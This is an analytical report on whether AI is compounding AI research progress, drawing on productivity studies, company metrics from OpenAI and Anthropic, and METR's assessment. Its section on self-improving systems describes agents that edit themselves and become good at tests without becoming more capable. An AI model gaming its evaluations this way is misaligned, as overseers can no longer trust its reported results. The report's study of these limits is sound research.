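The study also covers four app marketplaces. Releases of new apps had increased since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not increased. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use, which includes most of the code behind AI research.

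Neither of these studies isolates the effect of replacing one model with a better one. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* compares kinds of tool, and autonomous agents differ from autocomplete in more than the model inside them. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) criticizes earlier comparisons between agents for mixing the effects of the model, the tool and the people using it. Its title suggests that a gain on a benchmark does not necessarily bring a matching gain in work.

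### How a gain shrinks along a chain of tasks

Suppose a change to some software takes ten hours, five to write and five to review and test. AI makes the writing ten times as fast, so it takes half an hour. The whole job now takes 5.5 hours, and the programmer is 1.82 times as productive. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is 0.5 and s is 10. Even if writing took no time, the overall speed-up would be only 2. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

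The company gets the full 1.82-fold increase in output only if the time it saves on writing goes into reviewing. Suppose five people write and five others review, and all ten are fully busy. Writing ten times as fast adds nothing to output at first, because the reviewers can't keep up. To get the full increase, the company has to move about four of the five writers to reviewing.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means extra code is a poor replacement for human work at the later stages. If the two are weighted equally, ten times as much code with the same human effort would produce 1.26 times as much finished work. This calculation is only a rough illustration because their model has several stages, but the result is close to the gain they found in releases.

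At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the reversal rate would miss many faults. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic too.

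These limits can loosen quickly if AI also takes over the slow stages. In the ten-hour example, making the second half five times as fast would cut the job from 5.5 hours to 1.5 and raise the overall speed-up from 1.82 times to 6.7 times. A small effect on finished work today is therefore weak evidence about the effect once AI can review and test reliably.

People also change which tasks they do when AI speeds some of them up. Suppose AI takes an hour to build a chart tool that would have taken a researcher 20 hours. She appears to save 19 hours, but if the tool is worth only two hours of her usual work, she gains only one. Epoch AI warns that estimates of uplift based on engineers' output are upper bounds for this reason, and METR (2026) asks about speed and value separately in a survey. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) calculates that fivefold time savings on the tasks people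 give to Claude would raise output by about 17%, if those tasks make up about 11% of all work by value. METR thinks 17% is probably too high, because people choose the tasks on which AI saves the most time.

A gain of the size He and colleagues found would create a weak feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that an uplift of 1.46 gives a loop strength of about 0.15, far short of 1, even if people's work is the only limit on research. Researchers at an AI company may gain more than programmers at a business-software company, but they also have to wait for experiments.

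### AI as the researcher

Companies have also tested whether AI can do the research itself. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

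The multiple depends heavily on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns that it doesn't represent a speed-up in real training. The comparison between Claude models is more informative, and shows that they have become much better at one part of AI research, which is an ingredient of compounding. But each model starts from the same code, without access to what earlier models discovered, so the test is not itself a feedback loop.

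In another experiment, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study how well a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. The agents scored points for closing the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They shared their findings, so later experiments could build on earlier ones. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. It is therefore unclear whether the discovery would improve the next Claude or speed up the next round of research.

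In both experiments, the agents could keep trying until a score went up. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested research that has no such score. They found two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and further credit for running experiments on AI chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

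They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in their rented machines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' judgement was much worse. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

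The agents built each draft on the previous one, but the papers never reached an acceptable standard. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the new attempt failed in nearly all the same ways.

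Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. Anonymous conference reviews have problems too. NeurIPS ran its selection process twice on the same papers and found that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the ones that are accepted.

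Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, as researchers scale something up, find out what breaks and fix it. The rejected papers matter less than the 52-fold speed-up if Anthropic is right, and more if progress depends mainly on recognising which ideas deserve a large experiment.

### Systems that improve themselves

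A self-improving system's gains compound only if each round's improvements carry over to the next round and make it more productive. Many systems meet the first condition, but far fewer have clearly met the second.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically, and builds on the best ones. The model itself does not improve during the search. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and has cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which could help a later version of AlphaEvolve. But in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, 1% more effective compute corresponds to less than a tenth of a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

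The same limit applies to two projects from 2026. Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model. Agents run by the company Prime Intellect searched for faster ways to train nanoGPT. In both cases the training code improves, but the agent editing it stays the same, so later rounds will likely be less productive as the easy improvements run out.

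Other systems edit themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a growing collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and selects them by their scores on coding benchmarks. New agents inherit earlier improvements. Since rewriting an agent is a coding task, an agent that codes better should also make better changes. However, parts of the selection process stay fixed.

*递归自我改进* (2026), a review of self-improving systems in the Chinese business magazine Huxiu, describes several more recent ones. AIDE², made by the company Weco, is a research agent that studies and edits its own program. In eight days of autonomous work, it found seven successive improvements to how it searches for solutions, remembers results and handles long contexts. Each accepted version did the research for the next round. On four sets of tasks not used in the process, the final agent matched or beat one that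 human engineers had refined.

AIDE² carried its improvements forward and became better at research tasks, but its seven improvements in eight days don't show whether the later ones came faster or were more valuable because the agent had improved. To find out, researchers could run the loop twice from the same starting point. In one run, the newest version would make each change, and in the other, the original version would make all of them. If the agent is getting better at improving itself, the first run should pull further ahead with each round.

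ELITE, which appeared in November 2026, runs several copies of a coding agent that try different changes, then combines the changes that work together. The combined agent starts the next round. According to Huxiu, this raised the agent's score on the SWE-bench Pro coding benchmark from 60.0% to 85.6%. ELITE took about a ninth as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which reached 86.7%. But people designed the faster procedure, so the time saved is not evidence that ELITE learned to improve itself more quickly.

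AIDE² and ELITE change only the software around a model, so the model's own limits may eventually limit their gains. Self-Rewriting lets a model edit its own parameters. Huxiu reports that the method raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on new mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points, and that scores rose for eight consecutive rounds. The changes carried over between rounds, but scores could have risen eight times whether the gains were growing, steady or shrinking. The method either did not improve smaller models or made them worse.

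An agent that repeatedly edits itself can also become good at its tests without becoming more capable. RRSI, another system from 2026, limits how much an agent can change at once and rejects edits that seem to exploit a particular test. Compared with unrestricted self-editing, these restrictions raised scores by up to 6.0 percentage points on the tasks used for improvement and up to 4.3 points on unfamiliar tasks.

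Verification made up 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement in *RSI Tax*, a study cited by Huxiu. Even if AI could propose changes for free, the total cost would fall by only 6% to 25%, and the same budget would cover at most 1.34 times as many rounds of self-improvement. Huxiu says an important sign of a new stage would be a system that makes its own next round cheaper.

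## Measurements from inside the AI companies

Unlike outside researchers, AI companies can observe their own staff using unreleased models to build the next ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published figures on this in the autumn of 2026. Some count how much AI the researchers use, how much code they write or how many experiments they run. Others estimate how often AI completes a task, or how capable the finished models are. Heavier use and more activity are evidence of compounding only if they make capability rise faster.

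OpenAI has published the most detail. It released *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* on 6 September 2026 and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November.

### How much AI the researchers use

OpenAI values its researchers' use of coding agents at the list prices customers pay, not at what the agents cost to run. The table combines figures from OpenAI's two reports with September figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. One researcher in ten uses more than the amount in the bottom row.

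| Daily use at list prices | Mid-August 2026 | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

Median usage roughly quadrupled in about two months. OpenAI adds that the heaviest users are pulling further ahead, and they did from September to October. But if both reports count usage the same way, the relative gap was wider in August, when the 90th percentile was nearly twelve times the median, than in October, when it was about ten times.

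The agents also ran for longer. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day between May and October. An agent workday is eight hours of continuous running. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

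An agent that runs for eight hours doesn't necessarily do eight hours of a person's work. It may wait for a test to finish, repeat a mistake or write code that the researcher throws away, and a faster agent would log less time for the same job. Spending can also rise because researchers choose a more expensive model or let it reason for longer. They don't pay the bill themselves, so they have little reason not to run an extra agent that adds almost nothing.

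A survey of 101 research staff gives a better idea of what the agents are worth. OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its compute. If a team that lost 40% of its people but kept the agents would get as much done as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive.

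The two answers together also imply a figure for research as a whole. Suppose that output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula, with a labour share of s, and that losing 40% of the staff would hurt as much as losing 30% of the compute. Then

0.6^s = 0.7^(1 − s), so s ≈ 0.41

gain in research output from the agents = 1 / 0.6^0.41 ≈ 1.23

That is close to Todd's estimate that AI had made research about 1.2 times faster overall. The agreement is weak evidence, because these are opinions, and the programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own gains. The staff may also have assumed that they could still use older agents. If so, their answers understate the value of AI as a whole.

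### More code and more experiments

Google's AI writes more than 75% of the company's production code, according to Huxiu, but only 11.9% of pull requests involve little human interaction. People are therefore still substantially involved in about seven of every eight changes, whether by specifying, correcting or reviewing them. The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure how much faster engineers work, since it could be 75% whether they produce ten times as much as before or the same amount.

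OpenAI counts output more directly. Code per active contributor has risen several-fold from its level before 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours*. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level in August 2026 since OpenAI's data began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that this rise coincided with greater use of its coding agent, Codex, but that the company also had much more compute by then.

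Figures like these do not measure progress. The Free Press Journal also reports that "output" for the typical research employee has risen 124-fold since December. The number appears in a sentence about the growth of agent usage, so it probably counts the text that agents generate. If useful research had risen 124-fold, the effect on OpenAI's models would have been far more obvious.

Running more experiments may not speed up progress much. Suppose a team tests its 100 most promising ideas and five work. Agents then let it test 200, but the second hundred are ideas it had ranked lower, and only two of those work. The team has doubled its experiments but made only 40% more useful discoveries. If it has no more compute than before, each experiment also gets half as much, so the team may miss methods that only help large models.

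A discovery also has to get into a released model. OpenAI says researchers have to design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build the software to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and add the improvement to a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main limits on progress. Safety work is already taking up more of their time. Documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase among OpenAI's major research areas.

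Chips appear to be scarce as well. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its most capable unreleased model, because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models used about 85% of the freed compute. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments to run. If ideas and experiments are already waiting for chips, agents that produce more of them will mostly add to the backlog, unless they also help researchers pick the best ones.

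### How often agents complete a task

OpenAI estimates success rates by having an AI classifier review the tasks researchers gave their agents. The classifier estimates how long each task would have taken a human and, when it can tell, judges whether the agent succeeded. In the November report, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

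These figures are more relevant to compounding than figures on spending or running time, because they come from real research and describe finished work. They vary widely by type of task, as the rates from OpenAI and iXBT show.

| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
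| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

This spread makes the overall trend harder to interpret, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives this warning. If agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing code to run models, and monitoring grew from a tenth of the work to half, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI found a rise of about that size.

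The shift in the example is exaggerated, but its direction is realistic. OpenAI's September report found that the use of agents for monitoring and technical help, the two tasks in the table that agents do best, grew notably between January and August. But researchers may also have given better agents harder problems, as OpenAI's staff believe, which would make the rise in success look too small. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving October's agents a sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

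The results are also harder to interpret because people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks during the six months covered by the September report. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the definition allows for human direction and sets no minimum reliability.

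### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He puts the agents' 80% time horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible requests. For Google, which published similar data when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, he puts it at about nine minutes.

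Naam compares these with time horizons estimated from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, counting every five points as a doubling of the horizon. The benchmark-based horizons are about six hours, 41 times Google's figure, and about nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's. Some of this gap comes from extrapolating to models that METR has not measured. METR's highest measured 80% horizon, 3.1 hours, is only about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

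The two sets of times may also refer to different people. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI describes its lengths only as estimates of the time a human would take. If they reflect how long OpenAI's specialists would need, correcting for a tenfold difference in speed would shrink Naam's gaps to about 4 and 3, while correcting for a threefold difference would shrink them to about 14 and 11. Differences in expertise could explain much of each gap, but probably not all of it.

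A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months, without changing the growth rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend.

We can check this roughly by fitting METR's success curve to OpenAI's results for March and October. The calculation below treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, which are the midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

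| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, not far from the recent benchmark trend of about four. At 80%, it hardly grew, as Naam argues. The two differ because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are much less certain because they extend a curve based on two groups of long tasks down to tasks of a few minutes. October's exact match with Naam's number is partly luck, because his includes an adjustment and this calculation doesn't.

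An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of requests became impossible because of a broken tool, for example, an agent with October's curve would have its 50% horizon fall from 2.2 hours to 1.3 hours, but its 80% horizon would fall from 16 minutes to 2 minutes. Naam tried to correct for such failures and found that his conclusions changed little, but a small error in the correction would matter much more at 80% than at 50%.

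Reliability matters more when agents work unsupervised. If a researcher can check a result in a minute, an agent that succeeds half the time is very useful, because she can run several attempts and keep one that works. If agents must complete ten steps in a row without supervision and each step has an 80% chance of success, the whole project succeeds only 11% of the time. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence against AI doing research unsupervised in the near future than against AI speeding up human researchers.

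### Who leads the research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure the share of the company's AI research and development that AI leads. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate work that another Claude model did, or the ratings might drift if Anthropic switches to a newer model. Human ratings of a random sample would test for both problems.

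Even if the index is perfectly accurate, it measures Claude's share of the work rather than how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% that Claude leads used to take 26% of the researchers' time and now takes none, they can do 1.35 times as much. Claude very likely also helps with the other 74%, which would increase the gain, but supervising Claude takes time, which would reduce it. Still, if Anthropic applied the same standard in both months, Claude went from leading almost none of the research to leading about a quarter of it in six months.

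OpenAI asked researchers whether people or AI had come up with the key ideas behind two recent models. According to Infobae, those who worked on pre-training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea, although AI had helped implement the ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with important insights. Another had come up with the main idea himself, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

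Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the key ideas for both models. The evidence that AI is starting to contribute ideas therefore comes from a few people on one team. After a long conversation, they may also find it hard to say who thought of what. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of the text that agents generated, although a good plan can be short.

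OpenAI's staff still believe they are better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, and some complain that agents produce "AI slop" that people must check closely before using it at scale. One pre-training researcher had no confidence that this advantage would last. If it disappeared, the calculations based on today's labour share would soon be out of date, because AI would be improving the choice of experiments as well as running them.

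### How capable the new models are

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, falls below that level. Astra is the first model with this rating that OpenAI has released publicly. OpenAI's 2025 safety rules defined High as helping every researcher about as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, measured against how researchers worked in 2024. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model.

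The rating rests partly on tests of research skills, which Mowshowitz lists in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In one, the model has to find out why past OpenAI experiments failed, and in another it has to write faster code for an OpenAI chip. Others involve training models, including a version of the nanoGPT task, where Mowshowitz calls the improvement a huge jump. In the public nanoGPT competition, by contrast, AI had contributed only a fairly small share of the total gain. OpenAI's rating is therefore evidence that Astra can do useful research, but not that OpenAI's models are improving faster because of it.

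TechRadar reports that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the ECI, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024 on the original. The two versions use different benchmarks and cover different periods, so the difference may not be the modest acceleration it looks like. According to iXBT, OpenAI also cautions that its models score higher on its own version than on the original.

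OpenAI's best public score on Epoch AI's original index also rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the 16.4 points are not a sign of anything unusual inside the company. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's version of the index has too few data points to show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is on the trend or above it.

Agent use grew elevenfold between May and October without any clear increase in this rate. But much of the research behind Astra happened before agents became so common, so the effect of heavier use may not appear until later models. Also, if ideas are getting harder to find, the rate might have fallen without help from AI.

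In November OpenAI also published its models' log-perplexity, the kind of loss that scaling studies measure. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, apart from a temporary improvement with the larger GPT-4.5. It started improving again with GPT-5.3, was much lower by GPT-6.2, and is lower still for OpenAI's next internal model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 suddenly began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he thinks a similar jump is plausible in AI research.

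Log-perplexity does not measure what models learn after pre-training, which accounts for most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. The timing fits a growing contribution from AI, but larger training runs could have had the same effect. The base model of GPT-5.6 Sol scores about 0.82, so reaching 0.76 means reducing the loss by about 7%. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues gives an estimate of about 4.5 times the compute for this, or little more than a year's growth at the usual rate, though it is only a rough guide for different text. If OpenAI published each model's training compute alongside its log-perplexity, outsiders could estimate how much of the improvement came from better methods.

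## The independent assessment of Anthropic in 2026

Outsiders can't separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs without records that AI companies rarely share. Anthropic let METR see many of its records between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to AI. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI progress has begun to compound, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

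### What METR had access to

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and looked at data on headcount and AI use. According to METR's list, quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic also shared measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up research, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR mostly checked the company's records rather than making its own measurements.

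Those records covered three models that nobody outside the company could use, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

### How much faster

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

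The interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changes how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading.

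METR also made an overall estimate, which draws on the redacted evidence as well as the AECI, so nobody can reproduce it from the published numbers. Most of the staff who worked on the project think that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR adds that team members disagreed, and that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

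The table compares METR's figures with earlier ones. Anthropic's figures come from two system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Mowshowitz cites both, along with a forecast by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher.

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 times |
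| Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 times |
| METR, AECI | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 not surprising) |

METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 on the Haiku card because METR included newer unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The latest models were therefore further above the old trend than earlier models. That is some evidence against a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, but it is consistent with both a single lasting increase in the rate and a rate that is still rising.

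### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but steady growth in compute already contributed to the earlier rate of progress. For compute to explain the acceleration, its growth would have had to speed up a lot. In the earlier scaling example, compute grew 4.1-fold a year, algorithms improved threefold, and the index rose by 16 points. For faster compute growth alone to double that to 32 points, compute would have to grow about 50-fold a year. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and is very unlikely to have missed a change that large.

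METR then estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate has exactly doubled, Anthropic would still be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. AI would therefore be making overall progress about 1.67 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2).

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by making fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. As Rodriguez describes the argument in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but none of them explains why it has lasted so long.

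The argument from persistence is weaker than it seems. Reasoning models steepened the trend in 2024, and it stayed steeper for nearly two years because companies kept expanding the new method. A breakthrough at Anthropic in late 2025 could likewise have steepened the trend for twelve months, and so could better data, if the company kept buying more.

METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. If the rate has been roughly constant since then, AI's contribution must have grown by about as much as the other contributions shrank. For example, if the extra progress is worth 13 points a year, AI might have supplied 5 of them in late 2025 and other causes 8, but by October 2026 AI would be supplying more than 10 and other causes less than 3. This shift is possible, because models improved a lot in that year and initial gains from a new method often fade. But confirming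 it would require monthly data, and Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the attribution.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next twelve months and found no sign of significant limits from algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as Anthropic gave it more detailed information. The finding about experiment compute is the most surprising, given how scarce chips seem to be at OpenAI. Anthropic redacted this analysis too, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has unusually many chips, unusually efficient experiments or a shortage that METR missed.

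### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much more in three steps.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year to the growth in effective compute. Doubling that growth means going from two units a year to four. Compute still contributes one, so algorithms must contribute three, which is three times as much as before. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the growth, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

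In the second step, Cotra separates labour from experiment compute, using the Cobb-Douglas model with equal weight on each. Research output then grows with the square root of labour, so making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that moves faster uses up the easy ideas sooner. Human staff and compute keep growing at about their old rates, which were enough only for the old pace, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to sustain the new one. Cotra estimates that after several months the uplift needed is perhaps tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain.

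The earlier growth equation shows how uncertain this is. Suppose that algorithms used to become three times as efficient each year, and that with r = 1 every doubling of efficiency makes further progress twice as hard. At three times the old speed, six months of work makes algorithms 5.2 times as efficient, instead of 1.7 times. That is three times the efficiency on the old trend, so further progress is three times as hard. Research effort must then be 3 × 3 = 9 times its old trend to cover both the higher speed and the added difficulty, which takes 81 times as much labour. The table gives the same calculation for other speeds and for Ho and Whitfill's higher estimate of the returns to research. It assumes that doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress when ideas are equally hard to find.

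| Speed of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift at the start | After six months, r = 1.89 | After six months, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 2.5 times | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 3 times | 9 | 29 | 81 |

Cotra's tenfold figure is near the low end of the later columns. The higher numbers are hard to believe, since even Anthropic's staff don't claim them. If the table's assumptions are roughly right, algorithmic progress has probably sped up by closer to 2 times than 3, or AI has been contributing to the speed-up for only a few months. Labour might also matter more than experiments, in which case a smaller uplift would be enough.

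A tenfold uplift in this sense is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which a researcher experiences ten days for every day outside, and so thinks, reads, types and talks ten times as fast.

She also extends the trend and finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. This depends on each gain in capability continuing to increase the uplift by as much as the model requires, but the AECI result covers only one doubling of the rate. Cotra agrees in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

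### The staff polls

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra says the 12-fold figure is surprisingly close to her estimate of ten.

The match should count for little. Cotra's estimate could easily be 5 or 30. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't translate directly into a gain for the company. The programmers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed with AI by about half. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate by the same proportion, their estimate of 12 would drop to about 8, but there is no particular reason to expect the same error.

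Staff may also be reporting the time they save instead of the value they gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an earlier report of a fourfold gain and suggests a stricter test. Under this test, the gain is fourfold if Anthropic would be equally happy for its staff to lose all AI assistance but do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research thought a gain of that size very unlikely.

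The estimate based on code output is lower. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies an uplift of more than 2 for researchers from coding agents alone, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. A lower limit of 2 in the spring is compatible with an uplift of 10 in October, but is only weak evidence for it.

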